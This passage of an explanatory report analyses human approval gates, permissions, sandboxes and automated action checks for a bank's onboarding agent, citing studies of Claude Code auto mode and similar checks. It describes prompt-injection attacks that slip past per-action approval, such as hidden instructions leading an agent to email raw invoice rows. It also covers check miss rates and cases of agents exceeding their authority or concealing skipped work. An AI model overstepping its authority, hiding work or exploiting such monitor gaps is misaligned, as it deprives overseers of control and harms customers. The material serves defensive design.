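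At 400 customers a day, the bank could collect 300 letters on the first day. It shouldn't stop there, because the rule is misleading in several situations.

Checkers miss errors, so "no errors" means only that nobody found any. If staff catch only half of the bad letters, 300 letters with no errors found support an upper bound of 2% on the share that are bad. If they catch 13.6%, the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers stopped, the bound rises to about 7%.

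**The cases aren't independent.** If the 300 letters are 30 groups of ten near-identical ones, the bank learns little more than it would from 30 letters, and the bound is about 10%.

**The dangerous cases are rare.** The agent mustn't reveal to a customer that the bank suspects money laundering. If 8 of the 400 daily files are suspicious, 300 letters will include only about six to such customers. Even if none of those six reveals the suspicion, the agent could still be revealing it 39% of the time. Collecting 300 real cases would take about 38 working days, so the bank would do better to write test cases and run them in shadow mode.

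Even if the result is sound, an error rate just under 1% could mean nearly four letters with errors a day. Whether the bank can accept that depends on what the errors are.

### When old evidence stops counting

The rule of three assumes that future cases come from the same source as the tested ones and that the same agent handles them. A new model version violates the second assumption. Pan and colleagues found that upgrades can break an agent's workflow because the instructions and tests around it fit the old model's behaviour. One team they interviewed kept old models running alongside new ones for this reason. GPT-6.2's omissions are another example of a newer model doing worse on something that matters to a reviewer.

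The bank should therefore fix the model version in its contract, if the supplier allows it, and treat an upgrade as a new agent. It can reuse the 300 stored cases to test the new version. Running them is quick because the agent works faster than the staff who checked the first version's letters. But somebody still has to check the new answers, and the stored cases cover only situations the bank has already met.

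An agent's past record is weaker evidence of its reliability when the kinds of case change, even if the agent stays the same. Three hundred letters to domestic companies provide very little evidence of how well it will handle foreign trusts. Criminals may also change their applications once they learn what gets through, so a good record last year can be partly due to the absence of attacks that nobody had tried yet.

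Sampling can detect such changes, but only after some errors have taken effect. Suppose the bank has the agent write to all 400 customers a day, and staff read 20 of the letters after they go out. If a change raises the error rate to 5%, the sample has a 64% chance of including a bad letter on the first day and a 95% chance within three days. By then the agent has sent about 60 bad letters. A larger sample would find the problem sooner, but staff would have to read more letters.

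### What should make the bank withdraw the agent

The bank should decide in advance what would make it withdraw the agent's authority, because staff can usually find a reason why any particular error was a one-off. A withdrawal trigger stops the agent from handling a whole class of cases alone, whereas an escalation threshold sends a single case to a person.

One type of trigger is a count of errors. The bank reads 20 letters a day, or 100 in a working week. If it withdraws the agent after four or more errors in a week, an agent with a true error rate of 1% would set off the trigger by chance in about 2% of weeks, and one whose rate had risen to 5% would do so in about 74% of weeks. A lower threshold would catch more bad agents but also suspend more good ones.

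The bank should stop the agent the first time it makes one of the most serious errors, and keep it stopped until someone understands the cause. These errors include telling a customer about a money-laundering analysis, sending an owner's passport details to a stranger, and writing a summary that conceals a failed search, since the bank may have relied on other summaries like it. A change to the model, its instructions or its tools should return the agent to shadow mode even if nobody has found an error. The agent's authority should also lapse if staff stop reading the daily sample, because the bank then no longer has evidence that the agent is working.

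Withdrawing delegation also requires people who can take over. If every customer's letter needed approval, at three minutes each, the bank would have 20 more hours of review a day, enough to fully occupy two and a half people on eight-hour shifts. A bank that had cut those jobs would have to slow its onboarding or leave a faulty agent running.

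## Which steps should wait for a person?

Approval is worthwhile when the losses it prevents exceed what it costs. If an action has a probability p of being wrong and a wrong one costs L, the expected loss without review is pL. A review costs c in staff time and delay. The reviewer catches a wrong action with probability d, which reduces the expected loss from errors to p(1 − d)L. But they also reject good actions with probability f, at a cost of K each. So a person should review the action if

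p·d·L > c + (1 − p)·f·K

Suppose 1% of an agent's actions are wrong, a review takes three minutes at $100 an hour (so c is $5), and reviewers never reject a good action. If they catch 80% of the bad ones, review saves money when an error costs more than $625. If they catch only 13.6%, like Anthropic's testers, an error must cost more than about $3,700 for review to save money. If the reviewers with the 80% catch rate also rejected 2% of good actions, each costing $500, the break-even loss would rise from $625 to about $1,860.

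The burden of a review depends on the kind of work and on how many other cases are waiting. *The Checking Problem* (2026), a paper on AI in regulated firms, argues that an AI tool is worth using even if a person reviews all its output, provided that checking takes much less work than producing it, as when software extracts figures from a form. In work that depends on judgement, checking takes nearly as much work as deciding. Bartolucci and Vivo value a reviewer's time by the extra waiting it causes for other cases, so a review that is worthwhile on a quiet morning may not be on a busy afternoon.

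A reviewer can also check only part of the work. In an experiment in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer looked for planted errors in AI drafts. Each lookup took 3 minutes, and each missed error wasted 10 hours. Nine lookups caught every error, so making all nine saved time overall if more than 4.5% of drafts were wrong. A single lookup caught 32% of the errors, which saved time if more than 1.6% of drafts were wrong.

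The loss from an early error includes the damage it does to later steps. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) offers a conceptual model in which harm per action grows with the share of actions that nobody reviews. The cheapest policy in this model is to review about a fifth of actions when the expected harm from one unreviewed action is about a third of the cost of reviewing it, and 92% of actions when the harm is 80% of that cost. If errors did not spread, the best policy would be to review either everything or nothing.

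### What the rule leaves out

Some duties apply regardless of the expected loss. From July 2027, an EU bank can't skip human involvement in accepting or refusing a customer just because the expected loss is below $625. A refused applicant may have a good claim to a hearing even if the refusal was correct, and the formula doesn't count that claim. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), a paper on AI code review, treats human responsibility as a constraint that comes before any calculation of expected loss, so a low error rate alone doesn't justify removing human approval.

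The answer also depends on whose losses the bank counts. If L includes only the bank's own fines and write-offs, the bank will review too little, because the victims of a front company bear much of the harm.

The rule is least useful for rare disasters. Suppose an error would cost $50 million and a $5 review catches 80% of such errors. Review then pays for itself if the agent makes this error more than once in eight million actions, but the bank has no way to measure so low a rate. By the rule of three, the bank would need about 24 million cases without an error to show that the rate is below one in eight million. That is well over a century of the example bank's files.

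Expected loss is also the same for one loss of $50 million as for 50,000 losses of $1,000, although only the first might close the bank. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) proposes a separate limit for each critical kind of error, such as a wrong amount or account number, so that good average performance can't make up for exceeding any one limit.

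### Irreversibility, outside effects and novelty

Because p and L are hard to estimate, organisations often base their gates on observable features of an action. IMDA recommends human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI in software security, considers reversibility the most important criterion, because being able to undo an error turns it into a cost. If the bank can undo an action, L is roughly the cost of undoing it plus any harm in the meantime.

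Effects outside the organisation make L larger and harder to estimate, since the bank can't recall a letter once an outsider has read it. When a case is of a new kind, p is uncertain because the agent's record covers other kinds. The Singapore framework also recommends automated systems that flag unusual agent behaviour, according to CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*.

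Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort agents' actions into five classes and suggest a policy for each. The last column applies them to the example bank:

| Class | Can the agent's action be undone? | Suggested policy | Bank example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | It changes nothing | Act alone | Read the company register |
| R1 | Yes, exactly | Act, then notify | Edit a draft rating after saving the old one |
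| R2 | A further step of known, limited cost gives an acceptable equivalent | Ask, or stay within an approved budget | Order a refundable register extract |
| R3 | Only with a person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Ask each time | Block a customer's access to an account |
| R4 | No | Never act alone | Send a customer's details to someone outside |

An action belongs in R1 only if the system has a full record of the earlier state, the agent has the authority to restore that state without anyone's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Even then, undoing the action can do damage. In tests where someone else edited a file after the agent did, restoring the saved copy always erased that person's work. The bank could similarly lose an officer's correction by restoring an old risk rating.

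People may disagree about how to assign the classes. When Sufi reviewed 148 tools with AI suggestions, the ratings matched the project's own draft labels for only 75 and were higher for 67. Some of the disagreement was about whether to count incidental effects, such as a notification that reaches an outsider.

A rule that agents may never take irreversible actions alone also seems too strict for small matters. A letter asking a customer for a document they have already sent is irreversible, but it mostly wastes their time. *We Fixed the Scorer First* points out that an irreversible mistake isn't infinitely bad. If a wrong publication is 10,000 times worse than a wrong review, an error rate 10,000 times lower gives the same expected loss.

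### Escalation by confidence

Whether a step waits for a person can also depend on the agent's confidence. In selective classification, a model handles the cases where its confidence is above a threshold and passes the rest to a person. Learning to defer trains a system to decide whether the model or the person should handle each case, based partly on how well the person is likely to do.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive the threshold from costs. If the agent's confidence matches how often it is right, it should act alone when its confidence is at least

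τ = 1 − (cost of escalating ÷ cost of an error)

If an error costs four times as much as an escalation, the threshold is 75%. If a review costs $5 and an error costs $625, it is 99.2%. These thresholds hold only if the reviewer is always right. Lonkar also subtracts the probability that the result is still wrong after review. If that probability is 0.2%, the threshold in the second example falls to 99%, because a less reliable reviewer makes escalation less useful. Each type of decision needs its own threshold, since the costs and the reviewers' accuracy differ.

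*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) shows that if the bank has time to review only some cases, it should pick those with the largest expected saving, after allowing for the reviewer's own mistakes. These aren't always the cases where the model is least confident. The bank could review a fairly confident decision about a large account before a doubtful one about a form. Sending cases to a person raises accuracy only if the person is more accurate than the model on those cases.

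An overconfident agent escalates too little. If it overstates its chance of being right by ten percentage points, a 95% threshold lets it act alone when that chance is only 85%. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on decisions that included loan approvals. When the researchers didn't tell the models how accurate a prediction was likely to be, the models overestimated their accuracy in 66% of the combinations of model and condition. Even when the researchers did tell them, some models preferred to act at around 54% accuracy, while others preferred to escalate until it passed 90%.

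A model's confidence can be accurate on average but far off for particular groups of cases. GPT-5-mini's average estimate of its own accuracy was 80%, close to the actual 78%, but it was 38 points too low for one group of loan applications and 27 points too high for one group of online comments. Giving it more time to reason and telling it the costs raised its share of correct escalation decisions from 65% to 87%. The eight models tested are well behind the best ones of late 2026, but a bank would still need to measure its own agent's escalation threshold.

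An agent's confidence is harder to use on long tasks, because the agent may change its approach several times before it finishes. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, asked five models for their confidence at every step of long research tasks. They measured how often a successful run had higher confidence than a failed one, where 50% is no better than chance. The figure was at most 60% halfway through and 85% at the end. So low confidence at the end is a useful reason to escalate, but it comes too late if the agent has already sent a letter.

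Even at the end of a task, a bank shouldn't treat an agent's confidence as the probability that it succeeded. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), one agent predicted success in 77% of cases and succeeded in 22%. Asking agents to look for bugs in their finished work tended to make their estimates more accurate. Training can also help. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) rewarded a small model when its confidence at each step matched the final outcome. In one simulated environment, this cut the average gap between confidence and success from 42 percentage points to below 12.

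A confidence threshold won't catch errors the agent makes with high confidence. If a company conceals an owner and the agent finds no sign of one, it may report high confidence and never escalate the file. The bank therefore needs to review some high-confidence cases too. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of a US food-benefits programme, supports this. When AI flagged only 60% of the errors it could detect, reviewing just the flagged cases brought 17 jurisdictions to their error target. Adding ordinary review, which can find errors in unflagged cases, raised that number to 25.

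### Approving an action, a plan or a result

A person who approves each action sees exactly what the agent is about to do, but often not the earlier steps that would show whether the action is a good idea. Approving a plan lets the person correct a misunderstanding before the agent starts work, which may be partly why Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only about 3% of single actions. But a person can't tell from a plan to "identify the owners and request any missing papers" whether the agent will find every owner. Approving the result lets the person judge the finished work, but by then the agent has already sent any letters.

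Checking only at the end can also waste time. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (*When Should Users Check?*, 2025) watched eight people supervise agents. When participants found a bad result, they usually went back to the beginning, searched for the first error, corrected it and waited for the agent to redo the rest. The researchers built a model that places checks to minimise the total expected time. More frequent checks add time when the agent makes no errors, but they reduce how much the person has to search and the agent has to redo after a mistake.

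The best spacing between human checks depends on where the agent tends to fail. In a five-step example, the agent succeeded 70% of the time at each of the first two steps and 85% at each of the last two. A person who had just checked step 1 should check again after step 2, but one who had just checked step 3 could wait until step 5. In a separate comparison, 48 people did simulated tasks both with checks along the way and with one check at the end. Checks along the way cut completion time by 13.5%, and 39 people preferred them.

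That result is about saving time on tasks the agent can redo. The model assumes that every check reveals whether the work so far is correct, and it has no term for irreversible errors. A bank could use the model to decide where to check the agent's research into owners, but the bank would still need a person to approve any action it can't undo.

### When permitted steps add up to a forbidden outcome

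Approving actions one at a time can fail even if the reviewer reads every request. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) describe a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an external auditor only the summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a report, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The agent is allowed to use email, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name looks ordinary, but the report contains the invoice rows, which the user had said not to send.

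The order of an agent's actions matters in other attacks too. Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded agent runs, including 29 attacks in which they could identify the action that served the attacker. Requiring approval before every action that changes something would have stopped 18 of them. The other 11 used web visits, which look like reading but can carry data out. Also requiring approval when an agent that had read data was about to contact an unapproved outside destination would have stopped all 29, and added only nine requests across 1,209 harmless runs.

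Hossain and colleagues propose basing approval on consequences. Their screen shows the user's original restriction, the exact action and a statement of its combined effect, with links to the supporting records. In the invoice case, the statement would be that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The reviewer still has to decide whether this breaks the restriction.

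They tested four screens on 80 volunteers, each of whom judged six harmful requests and six harmless ones:

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Exact details, the restriction and a full log | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
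| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. The further gain from organising it is uncertain. The adjusted difference was 7.9 percentage points, with a range from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. The consequence screen did no better than the log on violations that depended on a chain of several steps, as reviewers approved 7 of 30 with each. Half of the requests were harmful, so the volunteers had more reason to stay alert than a bank officer who rarely sees a bad file.

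A consequence statement can be wrong, and a reviewer may trust it too much. In a separate test, the software that traces these consequences recognised 107 of 120 violations. The links to the original records let the reviewer check the statement, but they help only if the reviewer opens them.

### What an approval should cover

An approval also has to apply to the action the agent actually takes. If the software records only that an officer approved a file, the agent could change the file afterwards. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) points out that a log entry such as "Alice approved" doesn't show what Alice saw or which rules applied.

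In their design, a separate program holds the password or key needed for the final action, so the agent can't act by itself. The program goes ahead only if the approval matches four things:

- the exact item, identified by a digital fingerprint that changes if anyone edits it
- the evidence that the reviewer saw
- the version of the policy in force
- the path that the agent took, which must include the required approval step

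If an officer approves an account for a company with three owners and the agent then adds a fourth to the file, the file's fingerprint no longer matches the approved version. The program therefore does not open the account and requests a new review. If the agent holds the key, it can bypass this check.

Under this design, an organisation can reuse an earlier approval only if the policy is the same, the relevant facts match and the original reviewer's authority is still valid. The system writes a new record each time. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested the design by reconstructing 271,035 past decisions from code review, translation and writing. The test shows that such records are feasible, but not that they prevent errors in a working bank. An approval that meets these conditions may also have been given carelessly.

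### How often designers include a person

Few published designs have an approval gate at all. Tang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows*, analysed 6,003 public workflows for n8n, a platform on which people connect AI models to email, databases and other services. They traced the path from each model's output to any outside action:

| What stands between the model and the action | Workflows | Share |
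|---|---|---|
| A person | 167 | 2.78% |
| Only software logic, such as a condition or a format check | 2,509 | 41.80% |
| Nothing | 1,592 | 26.52% |
| No path to an outside action found | 1,363 | 22.71% |
| No model step that the method could trace | 372 | 6.20% |

Even among the 4,268 workflows that could reach an outside action, only 167 (3.9%) had at least one path that waited for a person before that action. Some of those 167 may also have paths that don't wait.

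But these are public templates, many of them probably demonstrations, and they don't show what regulated firms do in private or what happens when the workflows run. Many of the outside actions may be harmless, such as saving a note to a database, and these wouldn't need approval under the expected-loss rule.

Software checks are a weaker substitute for human review than they may appear. One invoice workflow repairs badly formatted output, checks for duplicates and sends ambiguous cases to a person. If the model misreads an amount but formats it correctly, these checks may miss the error. Another template passes an approval request to a manager if nobody answers in time, which simple approval gates don't do.

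### Where the example bank should put its gates

The bank has 400 customers a day and must weigh each gate against the reviewers it can hire. This arrangement uses 55 hours of review, compared with 120 if a person approved every step:

| Step | What waits for a person | Hours a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Collect documents | Nothing | 0 |
| 2. Identify owners | 20 files with foreign or layered ownership, or a failed register search | 5 |
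| 3. Screen names | All 8 possible sanctions matches | 8 |
| 4. Set a risk rating | The officer decides it at step 6 | Included in step 6 |
| 5. Write for missing papers | 40 letters with free text or attachments, or to customers under suspicion | 2 |
| 6. Open or refuse the account | All 400 files | 40 |

Step 1 doesn't need to wait for a person, because the agent can fetch a document again and a wrong document has no effect until a later step uses it.

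At step 2, a person at the bank should check complicated files before the agent screens an incomplete list of names. A 15-minute check costs $25. If the agent misses an owner in 10% of these files and the checker finds 80% of the omissions, the check saves money when a missed owner costs more than about $310. For simple domestic companies with an error rate of 0.5%, that threshold would be $6,250, so it makes more sense to leave those files to the officer at step 6. In both cases, the person should start from the company register instead of the agent's list.

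Every possible sanctions match at step 3 should go to a person, since dealing with a sanctioned company may be illegal regardless of the expected loss. The agent can clear names that plainly don't match, but staff should check a sample of the cleared names for matches it missed.

The risk rating can wait until step 6 because it has no effect until the account opens. Deciding the rating and the account opening together meets the coming legal requirement without a second review.

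Step 5 is the most debatable. Under Waghmare and Sufi's classes, a person would have to approve every letter, which would take 20 hours a day instead of two. For a routine letter, though, the bank can limit the agent to choosing missing documents from a fixed list, while other software fills in the customer's address. If a wrong choice costs about $50 in wasted time and staff catch 80% of wrong choices, a $5 review saves money only if more than 12.5% of the letters are wrong. The bank could delegate these letters once the agent has passed its trial. Letters with free text or attachments should wait for a person, because they can reveal a money-laundering analysis or someone's passport details.

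The law will require human involvement at step 6 for every customer, and there is a good case for it anyway because money can leave soon after the account opens. The screen should show the officer, for example, that two owners come from today's register extract and a third only from the customer's own chart. The approval should apply only to that version of the file. If nobody answers, the account should stay closed and the request go to a manager.

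## What can replace approval of each action?

The gates proposed for the example bank leave most of its agent's 2,400 daily steps, including 360 routine letters, without individual approval. Other controls have to stop the harmful actions among those steps, and the right control depends partly on why an agent would take one.

### Four threats

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, lists four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action. It may exceed its authority while trying to help, as when an agent at Anthropic uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. It may make an honest mistake, such as treating a shared resource as a test copy. It may follow a prompt injection. Finally, the model may pursue aims of its own, which Anthropic said it didn't see in practice but tested for in every release.

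| Threat | Example at the bank | Controls that help most |
|---|---|---|
| Exceeding authority | The agent opens an account to save the officer time | Withholding the permission; checking actions against a written scope |
| Honest mistake | It writes to the wrong one of two companies with similar names | Delay, undo and volume limits |
| Prompt injection | Hidden text in an application asks for another customer's file | Isolation; screening of incoming documents |
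| A model with other aims | It conceals a search it chose not to run | Permissions and records that the agent can't change |

Removing a permission prevents an action whatever would have caused it. An agent with no access to the account system can't open an account by mistake, on its own initiative, or because it followed instructions in a document. But the bank can't remove the permissions the agent needs for its job, so an agent that must write letters can still write a bad one.

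### Controls that don't depend on judgement

Permissions are the most certain control if the bank puts them in the right place. Besanson ranks four places for a rule, from weakest to strongest: the agent's instructions, the code that runs the agent, the tool it uses, and systems outside the agent's software. If the bank only tells its agent never to open an account without approval, the rule works only as long as the model follows it. The account system can enforce the rule whatever the model does, by rejecting any request that lacks an officer's approval.

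Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the documentation for Claude Code, makes a similar distinction between limits a user states in conversation and fixed rules. A stated limit can be lost when the software shortens a long conversation, so Anthropic recommends a fixed rule for anything that needs a hard guarantee.

Agents can also pass work to other agents. Under Besanson's design, the receiving agent can use only the permissions that every agent and person in the chain holds. If the bank's onboarding agent can't open accounts, an agent it passes work to can't open one either. Reid and colleagues point out that these controls stop at the organisation's boundary. The bank can restrict its own agent, but not the one a customer's accountant uses to fill in the application.

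Spending and volume limits, which financial markets also use, restrict the damage without anyone having to identify the harmful action. If a fault made the bank's agent send the same letters repeatedly, a limit of 50 letters an hour would stop it after 50. The limit wouldn't help if the agent sent 36 wrong letters an hour, because that is its normal pace and is below the limit.

Isolation means running the agent in an environment, often called a sandbox, that restricts what it can reach. The part of the bank's agent that reads applicants' documents could run without email or access to other customers' files. Hidden instructions in an application then couldn't make it send those files to anyone. The instructions could still corrupt the agent's list of owners, so a person or program has to compare that list with the company register.

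Anthropic describes sandboxes as safe but hard to maintain, because someone must configure each new capability and network access weakens the isolation. Onboarding involves checking outside registers and sending letters to customers, so the bank could isolate only some of the work.

### Delaying an action or undoing it

A bank can sometimes create a period in which an agent's actions can still be undone. *Cordon* (2026) proposes holding an agent's outside effects until software has validated the whole transaction. If the transaction passes, the system releases the effects together; otherwise, it discards them and restores its own records to their earlier state.

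The example bank could hold its routine letters until five o'clock and cancel any of them before then. At five, a program would check whether any customer had two letters, whether each address matched the application, and whether the day's total looked normal. Customers would wait a few hours longer, but the program could examine combinations of actions that look harmless one at a time.

Undoing an action after it takes effect is harder. *Parallax* (2026) proposes saving enough state before any destructive action to undo it later, but acknowledges that this can't recall a sent email. It recommends human approval for irreversible actions outside the organisation.

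Even inside the organisation, someone may have changed the same record since the agent did. Waghmare and Sufi tested a program that merged the saved version with later edits. It kept both when they were in separate paragraphs. When edits overlapped, it left them unresolved, which is the right result because a person can then choose between them.

Few agent designs include a way to undo an action. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory between tasks, found one in only 27 of 435 works. Some of those 27 only correct the agent's stored facts, so even fewer offer a way to reverse an outside effect such as a payment. A bank that relies on undoing an agent's actions will probably have to build and test much of that capability itself.

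### Where each control acts

Besanson's SARC framework, the source of the queueing model used earlier, places controls at four points:

| Point | When it acts | Use at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-action gate | Before the action | Refuse to open an account without an officer's approval |
| Action-time monitor | During the action | Stop a register search when its cost reaches a limit |
| Post-action auditor | After the action and before the next one | Slow the agent down once it nears its hourly limit |
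| Escalation router | When another control refers a case | Send a possible sanctions match to an officer and record the decision |

If the agent must never break a rule, the check for that rule should come before the action, or during it if the action takes time, because a check afterwards can only prevent later violations.

Besanson tested the design on a simulated purchasing agent that placed 1,000 orders in each of 50 runs. The agent's goal was to spend as much as possible, which gave it a reason to break three rules. Orders above €50,000 needed approval, new suppliers needed a review, and the system was supposed to slow down once spending over 24 hours reached €475,000. The table gives the average number of violations per 1,000 orders:

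| Control | Large orders without approval | Times over the 24-hour threshold | New suppliers without review | Cases sent to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit afterwards | 26.8 | 950 | 132 | 0 |
| Filter on the agent's text | 19.4 | 947 | 133 | 0 |
| Fixed workflow rules | 0 | 936 | 129 | 0 |
| General policy software | 0 | 937 | 0 | 134 |
| SARC | 0 | 99 | 0 | 160 |

The results mostly follow from what Besanson programmed each system to do. SARC reduced overspending because it could respond by slowing the agent down, and Besanson acknowledges that the general policy software would probably do about as well with the same response. The zeros depend on the rules recognising every violation and on nothing bypassing them. When Besanson made the rules miss 10% of violations and enforcement fail 5% of the time, 3.7 large orders per 1,000 went through without approval.

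The simulation illustrates well why timing matters, but it doesn't estimate how well SARC would work in a real purchasing department. It also shows that SARC still needs people. At the simulation's six minutes per case, 160 referrals would take 16 hours of review.

Besanson wants these checks to use fixed rules wherever possible. Using a second language model to check whether each action is acceptable slows every step, and the second model can be as unpredictable as the first. This argument is persuasive for a rule about orders above €50,000. But it's much harder to write a fixed rule that detects when a letter reveals a money-laundering investigation, and a model may be the only automated check that can interpret the letter.

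### How Claude Code's auto mode works

Auto mode, the automated check in Anthropic's coding agent, combines fixed rules with a model's judgement. It handles each proposed action in this order:

1. Fixed rules apply first. Depending on the rule, they allow the action, block it or send it to a person.
2. Reading files and editing files inside the project mostly go ahead without a model's review. Users can inspect and reverse those edits later.
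3. A fast filter, which is a language model that answers only yes or no, examines most other actions. Its instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
4. If the filter flags an action, the model examines the same material again and reasons about it before deciding.
5. If the model blocks the action, the agent receives a reason and looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the software goes back to asking a person.

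If the check returns no decision, Claude Code blocks the action. Falling back to a person also requires someone to be there. In March, Anthropic's design ended an unattended session after repeated blocks. According to the current documentation, the blocked action doesn't run but the agent keeps working. A bank that runs its agent overnight might prefer the earlier behaviour, since repeated blocks could mean that someone is attacking the agent.

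Anthropic blocks some actions even if the user requests them, such as sending confidential data externally. A user can lift other blocks by specifically requesting the action, but a general request to "clean up" a project doesn't authorise a particular deletion.

The check receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or, generally, the documents it has read. This prevents the agent from arguing for a bad action and keeps hidden instructions in a document away from the check. Anthropic also found that the check performed worse on its set of harmful actions when given this extra material. But without it, the check may lack a fact it needs, such as who owns the file the agent proposes to delete. A separate program screens incoming documents and warns the agent about suspicious ones.

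OpenAI combines a similar check with a sandbox that isolates the agent. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a second agent that approves or denies actions crossing the sandbox boundary. According to OpenAI's documentation, this reviewer replaces the human approver without giving the first agent any new permissions. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* explains that the reviewer can approve low-risk actions, and high-risk ones if the user has given enough authorisation.

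### What the error rates would mean at the bank

In March 2026, Anthropic published error rates for auto mode, based on 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary work and 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. The fast filter alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of harmful ones. Adding the slower review cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. The slower review can only release actions the filter has flagged, so it can't catch anything the filter missed.

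Suppose that 24 of the example bank's 2,400 daily actions are harmful and that a person takes three minutes to review each alarm:

| Check | Alarms | Harmful actions among them | Harmful actions missed | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 224 | 22 | 2 | 11 hours |
| Filter and slower review | 29 | 20 | 4 | 1.5 hours |

This is only an illustration, because the rates come from coding and a bank's harmful actions would look different. Even for coding, the 17% miss rate is based on about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

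The bank could skip the slower review and have a person examine all 224 alarms. That would add 195 reviews a day, costing $975 at $5 each, and the person would see about 2.5 more harmful actions a day. If the reviewer stopped 80% of them and rejected no good actions, the extra reviews would pay for themselves if a harmful action cost more than about $490. If the reviewer stopped only 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, a harmful action would have to cost more than about $2,900.

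In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. At the bank, an officer who says "please finish this file today" hasn't agreed to skip the register search. A form that asks for specific approval of each exception would leave less to interpret.

Anthropic has since strengthened the check. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tested it with synthetic attacks for two weeks. After Anthropic's changes, the miss rate across those attacks fell from 12% to 7%. In a set of attacks that Anthropic hadn't seen, the check caught about half of those it had previously missed, but it also missed about 2% of those it had caught before.

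Anthropic later compared sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious unrequested harm in 2.4% of those in auto mode and 6.3% of those under manual approval, and the difference held at every level of severity. But if the systems flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, auto mode's percentage would be lower even if its check were no safer.

Anthropic also commissioned an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, to test 72 prompt injections ten times each. None succeeded against three Claude models using auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without auto mode, so the result mostly reflects the models' own resistance. Repeating the same 72 attacks provides less evidence than 720 different ones would. By the rule of three, 72 independent attacks with no successes only rule out success rates above about 4%. Simon Willison (2026), an independent developer,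 wants more outside confirmation of the result.

Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves. It also acknowledges that switching to a check with a 17% miss rate is arguably a step backwards for someone who already reviews every action carefully. In organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, Claude Code starts in manual mode unless someone chooses another setting.

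### When an agent and its check share a blind spot

Adding a second check helps much less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Two checks that each miss 17% of harmful actions would together miss about 3% if their errors were unrelated, but still 17% if they missed the same actions. For the bank's 24 harmful actions a day, that would mean fewer than one miss a day in the first case and about four in the second.

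*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that auto mode missed 81% of unauthorised actions in deliberately ambiguous cases. The paper attributes the difference from Anthropic's 17% to a different workload and does not treat the two results as contradictory.

Later work suggests that missing information causes much of the problem. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the permission checks in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on similar ambiguous tasks. The three checks approved between 54% and 93% of the actions that went beyond the user's authority. In 132 of 143 such actions, the rule that the agent broke appeared neither in the user's request nor in the output of the agent's tools, so neither the agent nor the check had been given it.

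Yang and colleagues then added a statement of what the agent was allowed to change and submitted the same actions to the checks again. Miss rates fell from 67–92% to 8–26%. The starting rates differ from the earlier ones because the checks don't always give the same answer twice. False alarms, where the checks blocked a permitted action, fell from 10–42% to 2–3%. When the agents repeated the tasks with the statement included, none proposed an unauthorised action in 384 runs.

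Using a stronger model didn't reliably make up for the lack of a clear statement. The number of misses didn't fall with Codex or Qwen Code. With Claude Code it fell from 10 of 24 to 1, but only because the stronger model refused to give any verdict in the slower review, and the software treats a refusal as a block. False alarms in a separate set of 224 permitted actions rose from 23 to 134.

Stating the rules may help less in practice. Yang and colleagues took their rule statements from the benchmark's answer key, so the rules were complete and correct, which a bank's own rules may not be. They also didn't test attackers who adapt to the check.

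Still, writing down the scope takes little work. The bank could specify that its agent may write only to businesses with an open application, only at the address on the application, and only to request documents on a standard list. Fixed rules could then enforce most of this without a model.

### What an audit trail must record

Auditing is less certain to prevent harm than the other controls, because it starts after the action. It can still reveal a pattern of errors, show who was responsible and help the bank repair the damage. But an audit trail doesn't restore anything by itself. A record of the earlier state is only one of the three conditions Waghmare and Sufi give for undoing an action exactly.

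Besanson specifies what each entry should contain. For a free-text letter at step 5, the bank's record might look like this:

| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| Who asked for the work? | Onboarding team, application 1182 |
| Which agent planned the action, and which carried it out? | The onboarding agent planned it; the letter agent sent it |
| Which tool did it use, and what changed? | Letter tool; letter 3 changed from "draft" to "sent" |
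| Under what authority did it act? | Permission to write to current applicants, version 4 |
| Which checks ran, and what were the results? | Address check passed; disclosure check referred the letter to a person |
| What did the person decide? | An officer approved this exact text at 14:10 |

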